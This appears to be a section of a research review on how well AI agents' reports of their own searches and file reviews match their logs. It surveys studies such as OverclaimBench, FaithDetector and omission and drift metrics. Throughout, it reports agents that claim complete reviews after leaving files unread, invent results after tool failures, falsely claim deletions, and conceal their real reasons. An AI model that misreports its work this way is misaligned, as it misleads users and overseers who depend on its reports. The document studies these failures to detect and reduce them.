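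Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find which agent in a deep research system introduced an error. They tested three open-source systems in which searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator (the lead agent) produces the final report. One of the systems, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

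The method compares each agent's output with the inputs that this agent received, and leaves aside whether the inputs were true. Take the sentence "free breakfasts raised attendance by two points" in an orchestrator's report. A judge model first looks for passages in the orchestrator's inputs that support the sentence, and then checks the citations. It can find four types of error:

- *Hallucination*: the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
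- *Uncited input reliance*: the inputs support it, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: cited passages support it, but the orchestrator left out the citation.
- *Insufficient citations*: the orchestrator cited some of the necessary sources and left out others.

To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with the orchestrator and works backwards. If the orchestrator's sentence fails the test, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise, it follows the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and repeats the test there. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to reports on 20 questions.

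| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors traced to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries of several pages) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, or lead agent, even though its researcher sub-agents made errors far more often. Much of what the sub-agents write never reaches the report. This suggests that a lead agent introduces many errors of its own as it writes, as well as passing on its sub-agents' mistakes. About 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

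The figure probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because the method stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invented a statistic and the orchestrator repeated it without the citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. The judge model is also imperfect. On a sample of 50 sentences, its verdict matched the human annotators' 76% of the time.

In deep research systems, errors sometimes pass from a sub-agent all the way up to the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a searcher agent made up a claim, and the researcher agent and the orchestrator both repeated it unchanged. The case is direct evidence for this cause, but the study covered statements about the topic and their citations. It did not trace statements about the search, such as "searched ERIC". The same method could trace these if it compared each sub-agent's statements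 about its search with its tool calls.

Two small changes to AI-Q somewhat increased the share of claims that their citations supported. When the researchers gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the sub-agents' notes, the share rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. For a methods report, the equivalent of the first change would be to send the lead agent the sub-agents' tool calls along with their findings.

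### Rewards for apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader cannot tell whether the model did the work, a false report can score as high as a true one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes this point about tests of tool use. These tests mostly score the final answer, so a made-up result and an honest report of a failed tool call receive the same score whenever both lead to a wrong answer.

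Such scoring can favour a made-up result. Suppose the grader awards 1 point for an answer it accepts and 0 for anything else. An agent that reports a failed search gets 0. If it instead invents a plausible result, it gets 1 point with some probability $p$, because the guess may be right or the grader may not notice that it is wrong. Its expected score is then $p$, so inventing a result has the higher expected score whenever $p > 0$.

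Agents have behaved as this incentive would lead them to. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. The agent used up its query quota without deleting anything, but reported that it had deleted all eligible threads. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs on Spotify but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It reported only the additions.

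It is harder to establish whether training rewards caused this. The best evidence is OpenAI's diagnosis of its model o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Smyth and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the false claims in their file reviews, but they did not test it.

They also offer a second explanation, in which the graders made no mistakes. The training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer and more tedious tasks. A developer would need graders that check the work if the first explanation is right, and training tasks that tempt the model to skip some of it if the second is right.

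### Actions and reasons

A methods report usually covers what the agent did and why. "I searched ERIC" describes an action, and a complete log can show that it is false. "I left this study out because its design was weak" mainly gives a reason. A log can cast doubt on that reason by showing that the agent never opened the study, but it cannot confirm that the design led to the decision.

A model can describe its actions by reading the tool calls in its context, if they are still there. But to explain why it took those actions, it needs some access to the internal computation that led to the decision, or a good guess about it.

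Studies since 2023 have found that models often misstate their reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In other experiments, models with a bias towards certain answers gave respectable-sounding justifications that did not mention the bias. People in psychology experiments from the 1970s also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

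Research published in 2026 is mixed on how well models can report their own processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models can report their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found evidence of a causal link, since interfering with a model's internal state changed what the model reported. But *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* cites work in which models showed no privileged access when asked about their own understanding of language.

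*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses the experiment that comes closest to asking an agent why it rejected a study. Researchers trained models to choose between options using random weights for the options' attributes. They then asked the models, in a separate context, how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training.

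A correlation of about 0.5 is well above chance, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. The trained models may also have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing their decisions as they made them. Finally, the experiment tested accounts of stable preferences, but a user who reads "excluded for weak design" wants to know why the agent dropped one study on one occasion.

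### Training models to report honestly

If training can encourage false reports, perhaps it can also encourage honest ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that training can improve a model's ability to describe its own learned behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic compared several ways of making models more honest, and the best results came from training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty.

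In December 2025, OpenAI published work on training models to confess. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI addressed o3's false claims about its actions by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In the calculation above, this means an honest admission scores more than $p$. Impossible tasks are convenient because the grader knows in advance that any claim of success is false.

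Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing this remedy, on five file-review tasks, with 20 runs per model and task. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. Software compared the text returned by the tools with the contents of the files, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. A judge model then compared the agent's report with this record. In runs that left at least one file untouched, the models claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time. They misled the user in 93.6% of those runs when failures to mention the gap are also counted.

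This was not a controlled test of the training, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison, and it isn't clear how much of the o3 remedy OpenAI carried over to the newer models. The tasks were also possible, so an agent could have finished the work instead of admitting that it hadn't. The remedy may have reduced false claims from a higher level, but the results show that users can't assume the problem has gone away. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough. They cite experiments from 2025 in which standard safety training removed bad behaviour in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent.

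Honesty training also can't help with every cause of a wrong account. Anthropic was concerned with models that make statements they believe to be false. A model that has lost the record of its early searches, or that relies on a sub-agent's false statement, can mislead the user without making such statements. It needs better information, which the harness could supply by giving it a list of its tool calls just before it writes the methods report.

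A developer with access to the log could extend the training beyond impossible tasks. The grader could compare each statement about a search with the log, and reward an accurate statement such as "I read nine pages and could not open three" over a false one such as "I read 20 studies in full". Statements about reasons are much harder to train this way, because the grader has no record of the true reason except in experiments with planted hints or weights.

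## How often reports and logs disagree

A methods report can differ from the retrieval log in two ways. An *overclaim* is a statement that the agent did something the log shows it did not do, such as "I read 20 studies in full" when the harness delivered nine pages. An *omission* is something the log shows but the methods report leaves out. It can be an action, such as opening the study that found no effect of school breakfasts, or a gap, such as search results the agent never opened.

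Overclaims are easier to count than omissions because each one starts from a sentence that a rater can check. To count omissions, researchers first have to decide what the report should have mentioned. Smyth and colleagues count an omission when an agent leaves part of its assigned work undone and doesn't disclose it, which happened in 27.5% of the incomplete reviews they studied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count every tool call that the report doesn't mention, and they found that the average report omits 90.6% of the log. Because the two studies measured different things, the second figure doesn't mean that agents hide more than the first one suggests.

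### Claims of complete reviews

OverclaimBench, the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues described earlier, gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. Two of its five tasks use documents. In one, the agent plans a software team's next round of work from 519 backlog documents, and in the other it checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The other three use code: a security audit (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The agent must also say in the brief how it scoped its review, and that part is close to a methods report.

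Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as "touched" if the agent retrieved a single line unique to it, even through a keyword search, which favours the agents.

Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 (27.5%) it didn't disclose the gap, and in the remaining 152 (19.6%) it admitted that its review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call the briefs in the first two groups misleading. These make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, which is the paper's headline figure, and 54.6% of all 1,140 runs.

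| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Claimed a complete review | Did not disclose the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
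| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs in which the model left a file untouched. Every model misled the user in more than half of these runs, but in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, so a rater who counted only overclaims would rank it by far the most honest. Yet it disclosed the omission in only 20 of its 82 incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the omission or denied it.

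In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Reports that omit how much went unread tend to use a verb that can be mistaken for "read". GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling code means having a program translate it, so the model doesn't have to see the text. Gemini wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" after opening 24 of the 519 files that made them up. In a literature search, "screened", "considered" and "surveyed" could mislead in the same way.

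An honest statement can be short. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each brief overclaimed, omitted the gap or disclosed it. To test the judge, Smyth and colleagues had it classify each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a brief was an overclaim or an omission, so the total number of misleading briefs is more reliable than the split between those two categories. Repetition tests only the judge's consistency and would not reveal a phrase it misread the same way all eight times.

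The lenient rule misses another kind of overclaim. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of their lines, and the test counted this as a complete review. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The equivalent in a literature search would be an agent that receives only the first page of each of 20 papers and reports reading all 20.

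#### What the unread files contained

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that did not disclose the gap in their review missed 42.0%.

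The highest miss rate, 76.8%, came from the runs that admitted a gap, but many of these were proof reviews, in which the defects were especially hard to find. An agent misses defects mainly because it hasn't read the files that contain them, not because it makes a false claim. The false claim takes away the user's reason to check the unread files. The 1.8-fold difference pools tasks of very different difficulty, so it is only a rough measure of how much a user loses.

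Some agents missed a defect in text they had been given. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof on its own, some runs approved it after restating the faulty step in its correct form. In the same reports, the model also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described its usual version. Similarly, an agent that reads a trial of school breakfasts might describe the design such trials usually have rather than the one this trial had. The description would be wrong even if the log confirmed that the agent had received the full text.

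#### The effect of delegation

The delegation experiment mentioned earlier consisted of 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. The agents had to use sub-agents in half the runs and work alone in the other half.

| | Working alone | Using sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
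| Incomplete reviews that misled the user | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All runs that misled the user | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, which shows that delegation did not make the reports on incomplete reviews any more honest. The last row, which follows from the two above it, shows that users still received fewer misleading briefs overall (183 instead of 276), because delegation nearly halved the number of incomplete reviews. A user would do better to have the agent delegate, but should be more suspicious of any delegated review that turns out to be incomplete. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the gaps left after delegation are small and the lead agent doesn't know about them, though the experiment did not test this.

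All these rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence for the defects across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

### Unfaithful claims in everyday coding work

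Concern about false accounts of work predates the models in OverclaimBench. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues cite this investigation as confirmation that agents claim actions they never took. Developers now check for the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Developers can see far more of their models' work than outsiders can, but they choose what to test and what to publish.

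Records of ordinary work show what users encounter better than a deliberately difficult test does. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues, who analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. This is a share of the problems that developers raised, so it doesn't show how many reports were wrong, and it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed.

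In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They took at most one report from each session, whether or not anyone had complained, and compared its claims with the conversation and tool records that came before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

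"Unfaithful" covers more than overclaiming. It includes claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records support. For example, an agent that changes some code and reports that the crash is fixed may describe its actions accurately and still make an unfaithful claim about the result. This broader definition makes the 37% hard to compare with the 54.6% of OverclaimBench runs that ended in a misleading brief, even though both are shares of all reports.

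The 37% could be too low for these reports, because Yang and colleagues kept reports in the total even when the surviving records could not settle every claim. They also say the figure describes only their sample, not the whole collection. People who write private company software may use agents differently from the developers in SWE-chat, who work in public repositories and chose to share their logs.

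#### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues took their four categories from a different set of cases, made up of 339 claims that an agent conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They did not study literature searches, but the last column below suggests what each category might look like in one.

| Category | Claims | Example from a coding session | Possible counterpart in a literature search |
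|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository | "The search is complete" after a search that left out one of the requested databases |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when its own listing contained 10 | "60 studies screened" for 60 search results |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause | "The journal blocks automated access" after one failed attempt to open a page |
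| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent placed a fix in a set of changes that had been final for an hour before the fix existed | A result from one trial credited to another |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to two categories.

Many of these agents had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests before it sent them to the wrong place. Its log showed plenty of effort, so a rater could catch the error only by comparing the destination in the log with the one the user had asked for. Similarly, a log with six successful searches supports "I searched" but not necessarily "I searched ERIC."

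Overstated success may dominate this set partly because users notice it. In one case, an agent tested a plugin only with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally. The user tried it straight away and it hung. Nothing crashes when an agent skips a database, so the reader of a literature synthesis gets no such signal. False claims about searching could therefore go unnoticed for longer than false claims about code, and few of them would appear in a collection of user complaints.

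#### Finding unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each one with the log. The four categories guide what it looks for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

They scored both methods with *macro-F1*. For each class of claim, faithful and unfaithful, F1 combines *precision* $P$ (the share of claims placed in the class that belong there) with *recall* $R$ (the share of claims in the class that the method found):

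$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. These scores understate the practical difference because most claims are faithful and easy to classify. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the baseline found 60%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the baseline.

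A rater who asks a capable model whether anything is wrong with a report, given its log, should therefore expect the model to miss many errors. More specific questions seem to help, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the categories rather than the rest of the procedure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations, which they used as the correct answers, may share errors with the detector.

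Some of FaithDetector's false alarms come from disagreement over how much evidence a claim needs. In one session, the agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The log showed that the file was absent before and that the command succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it. The same question arises when an agent writes that it read a page and the log records a successful fetch but not the text. A rater has to decide in advance whether the fetch is enough evidence for the claim.

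### How much of the log a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, so their study does not draw on an independent set of users. They asked how much of the agent's work its closing report mentions. If $L$ is the list of actions in the log and $R$ the list of claims in the report, omission is

$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \text{a claim in } R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}.$$

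The log in the school breakfast example contains 18 tool calls (6 searches and 12 attempts to open a page). If a methods report mentioned 3 of them, its omission would be $1 - 3/18 = 0.83$.

Across 5,115 coding sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. In a related test, a model used only the report to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an average F1 of 0.202 against the logs, so the report alone gave a poor idea of the process.

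Most of this omission occurs because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had 4 claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report with 4 claims about 59 actions has an omission score of at least $1 - 4/59 = 0.93$, however honest it is. This rule also penalises good summaries. "I opened nine pages" accurately covers nine tool calls but can match only one.

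#### When an omission matters

A methods report that listed every tool call would duplicate the log. Readers don't need to know that the agent opened a page twice, or that it reworded a query and got the same results. Human reviewers leave out these details too. An omission is *material* if a reader who knew about it would trust the synthesis less or draw a different conclusion from it.

Suppose two methods reports on the breakfast search each mention three tool calls. One lists three of the successful searches, and the other lists the three failed attempts to open a page. Both have an omission score of 0.83, but only the second shows that the agent may have cited studies it failed to read. Neither report mentions that the agent opened the study that found no effect. That omission is material because the user is deciding whether to pay for breakfasts.

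The formula also misses material omissions that leave no entry in the log. If the agent never searched ERIC, for example, the report cannot lose points for failing to mention it. Smyth and colleagues could detect such gaps because they knew which files the agent was supposed to review.

The raw score is a poor guide to whether the work was sound. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The paper's abstract describes omission as independent of later correction, but the difference is statistically significant. A rater would learn more from a short list of things that a report must mention, such as failed searches, sources the agent cited without opening, and studies it opened that contradict the conclusion.

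#### Drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start and then depart from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report follows what the agent planned or what it did. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then measured how much of the report each of the other two contains:

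$$C(R,X) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L).$$

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Rep, or *repair*, is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

To adapt this to a literature search, suppose an agent plans to search, open a paper and check it for retractions. The log shows that it searched twice and opened a paper, but its report describes all three planned steps. The plan contains all three reported steps in order, so $C(R,P) = 3/3$. The log contains only two of them in order, so $C(R,L) = 2/3$. Drift towards the plan is therefore $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, all of it due to the retraction check, which the agent reported but didn't do.

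In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, reports did not generally drift toward the plan. The median drift index was exactly zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of about 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents had followed the plan exactly, and closer to the plan when agents had largely abandoned it.

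This result barely changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for differences in the length of the three sequences, so those differences do not explain it. Some of the correlation might still be an artefact, because both measures use the log. A mislabelled action could increase both the apparent departure from the plan and the apparent drift. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also note that drift doesn't show intent and doesn't make a report's claims about outcomes false.

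If an agent planned to search PubMed, ERIC and Google Scholar but used one general search tool, drift would be a natural explanation for a methods report that lists the three databases. This measure would not detect it, because a planned search of ERIC and an actual search of the web could receive the same label. A rater would have to compare the names of the databases.

#### A judge that believed too much

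Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the reports' claims were false, but abandoned that part of the analysis when a check failed. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command to the log. A model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged most of the claims that the rules could not match. To test the model, a human coder who had not seen its verdicts decided whether anything in the log supported each of 99 claims it had judged.

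| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model labeled 66 of the 99 claims as supported, while the human coder labeled only 36 that way. They agreed on 55 claims, which is not much better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model labeled 37 claims as supported that the human did not, and the reverse happened only 7 times.

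One claim the human rejected was "All tests pass." The log for that session contained commands that searched the text of the tests, but none that ran them. A lenient reader could easily count those searches as support for the claim. Similarly, in a literature search, a model judge might accept "I searched ERIC" because the log contains a web query with "ERIC" in it.

Because of this check, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The omission figures are safer, because a judge that accepts too many matches would understate omission.

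OverclaimBench largely avoids this weakness, because its judge model only had to interpret the brief, while software settled the factual question. Raters of literature searches could divide the work the same way. Code can check whether the agent opened a page, and a person or model can then decide whether the agent claimed in its methods report to have opened it.

### Evidence from research agents

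Studies of research agents have mostly checked what the agents say about their topic, not what they say about their search. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a log-based check in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. They examined six agents on a set of 100 queries they call DeepHalluBench, broke each run into individual claims, and compared these with the sources the agent had retrieved. They counted a claim as *fabricated* if nothing retrieved supported it, and as *misattributed* if the cited source did not support it but another retrieved source did.

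| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Parts of the request that no action addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not measurable |

Between a fifth and a third of each agent's claims fell into one of the first two columns. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the queries because they had caused errors in two other agents, and designed the other 25 to have no answer. A true fact from a model's training could be counted as "fabricated" because no retrieved source contained it.

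The last column is more relevant to methods reports. Zhan and colleagues split each request into its separate conditions and checked whether any of the agent's planned actions addressed each one. If a user asks for randomised trials from low-income countries since 2015, an agent that ignores "low-income countries" should disclose that in its methods report. Salesforce's agent left more than a quarter of the conditions unaddressed. Zhan and colleagues did not check whether the agents disclosed these gaps, so the figure doesn't measure how often they omitted them.

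The records behind these figures are also weaker evidence than a retrieval log. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed each run from what the company's website displayed, which they describe as a proxy for the real process. Grok's website did not show the planning stage, so one of its figures is missing.

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (December 2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports by research agents into 14 types. The most common type, with 18.95% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent produces professional-sounding terms, methods or references that have no factual support. A false account of how the agent searched would fit this description, since it also makes a report look more rigorous than it is.

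The 18.95% is a share of failures, not of reports, and the category includes invented references and terms as well as invented methods. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that fabrication tended to occur alongside a failure to gather enough outside information. If that holds for methods reports, the agents that searched least would be the most likely to describe a search that didn't happen. The taxonomy covers failures in the reports and does not compare an agent's stated search with its log.

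### From file reviews to literature searches

OverclaimBench is the most relevant source on methods reports because it has agents describe what they covered and compares their answers with the logs. Its two document tasks are the closest to a literature review. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only those two tasks. All 40 of its reviews were incomplete, and 34 were misleading. These results cover one model on two tasks, but they show that the problem isn't confined to code.

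These rates are hard to apply to literature searches, mainly because a literature search has no fixed list of files. In OverclaimBench, the user asks for a review of 240 proofs, so an agent that opens 87 has left the work incomplete. But nobody expects a research agent to open every page its searches return. Whether a search is complete depends on the question, and a rater can't determine that from a log. The 67.9% figure for incomplete reviews therefore has no direct equivalent, which leaves the 80.4% without a clear base. A rater can still check for overclaims, because "I read 20 studies in full" can be compared with a log in the same way as "I read all 240 proofs."

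Other differences could raise or lower the rates. A methods report on a short search has less to cover than a report on 519 documents, and an agent with only a dozen page openings in its context may describe them more accurately. But users can run a program to find out whether it works, while they and graders may not notice a false claim about a database search. There is good reason to expect research agents to overclaim about their searches, but none of these studies supports a particular rate.

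A direct measurement would need the agent's account and the log from the same run, and much public data lacks one of the two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two collections of non-coding sessions for repeating their analysis, and found that one stored the agents' actions but none of their prose. Smyth and colleagues cite Ko and colleagues (2026) on "illusory completion" in search agents, which checks individual claims against the supporting actions or evidence. The method is similar, but claims about a topic need different evidence from claims about a search.

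The experiment would be fairly simple. Singha Roy and colleagues, whose figures on cited but unopened pages appear above, already had the reports and run records of six systems on 125 questions. They could also have prompted each system to state which databases it searched, how many sources it opened and which ones it could not open, then checked every answer against those records.

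## Exclusions and reasons, which a log cannot confirm alone

The agent in the school breakfast example reported that it left out six studies for weak design. When human reviewers write this, they mean that they looked at each study, compared it with a criterion and rejected it, but a model can write it about studies it never saw.

### Five ways for a source to be missing

A source can be absent from a synthesis for at least five reasons, and a model might call any of them an exclusion.

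| What happened to the source | What a complete log shows | An accurate description |
|---|---|---|
| No search returned it | It is in none of the lists of results | "My searches did not find it" |
| A search returned it, but the agent did not try to open it | It is in a list of results, with no request to open it | "Found but not opened" |
| The agent tried to open it and failed | A request that ended in an error | "I could not open it" |
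| The agent opened it and did not use it | A successful request and no citation | "Opened but not used" |
| The agent rejected it for a stated reason | The text the model received and, if the harness records decisions, the decision and the reason given | "Excluded because it had no comparison group" |

Only the last row describes an exclusion as reviewers use the term. Such an exclusion doesn't always require opening the page, since human reviewers reject many records on the title and abstract alone. An agent can do the same with search excerpts, provided it doesn't imply in its methods report that it read the studies in full.

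Forms for human screeners can record technical failures separately from judgments. *CARF* (2026) describes 5,161 records that experts screened for a review on causes of death. Their form had a separate code for a missing abstract or full text, which applied to 3 records, and 3,838 records failed the criterion that a study must contain cause-of-death data. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system in which a model screens the records, keeps any record for which the call to the model fails, so a technical error can't turn into an exclusion.

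Software can also remove sources before anyone decides whether to include them. In one run of *PARIS* (2026), which automates systematic reviews, the system included 93.9% of the records it screened. That figure overstates the search's precision, because the system had already discarded off-topic records during retrieval without counting them. If the log starts after such a filter, a discarded study looks the same as one that no search found.

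In the breakfast run, the searches returned 44 distinct pages, and the synthesis cites 13 of them, leaving 31. Assuming the agent opened only pages from its search results, it opened one of these 31, the study that found no effect. It never received the full text of the other 30, though it may have tried to open as many as three of them. So at most one of the six exclusions could have followed a full reading. The other five might be rejections based on excerpts, or the model might have made up the figure of six.

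### What a log can prove about a reason

If the harness never fetched a page, the log can show that "excluded after full-text review" is false. For the no-effect study, though, the log shows only that the harness fetched the page and that the synthesis doesn't cite it. The model may have left the study out because it judged the design weak, or because the result conflicted with a conclusion it had already drafted. It may also have lost the page when the harness compacted the context, and never decided whether to include the study.

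*ClaimReceipt* (2026) gives a definition that makes the problem precise. Let $r$ and $s$ be any two complete runs, $E(r)$ the part of $r$ that a record keeps, and $c(r)$ whether some claim is true of $r$. The record is sufficient for the claim if

$$c(r) \neq c(s) \;\Rightarrow\; E(r) \neq E(s).$$

A record can confirm a claim only if runs where the claim is true always have different records from runs where it is false. A complete log passes this test for "the agent opened the page" but not for "weak design was the reason", because two runs could have identical queries, pages and syntheses and still differ in why the model dropped the study. *ClaimReceipt*, which deals with records of transactions, explicitly does not claim that such records are sufficient for "latent intent". Adding the model's explanation to the record doesn't solve this, because the model could write the same explanation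 in both runs, and models often misstate their reasons, as the earlier section on wrong accounts describes.

A rater could read the study and find that it had no comparison group. That would make the exclusion defensible, but it wouldn't show that the agent excluded the study for that reason. A defensible exclusion may be enough for the user deciding about breakfasts, but it isn't enough for a training signal, because an agent that drops unwelcome findings will also drop them when the study is well designed.

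### "I found no contrary evidence"

This sentence would be false if the breakfast agent wrote it, because the agent opened a study that found no effect. If the agent had never come across that study, the sentence would be true, but readers could still infer little from it about whether contrary evidence exists.

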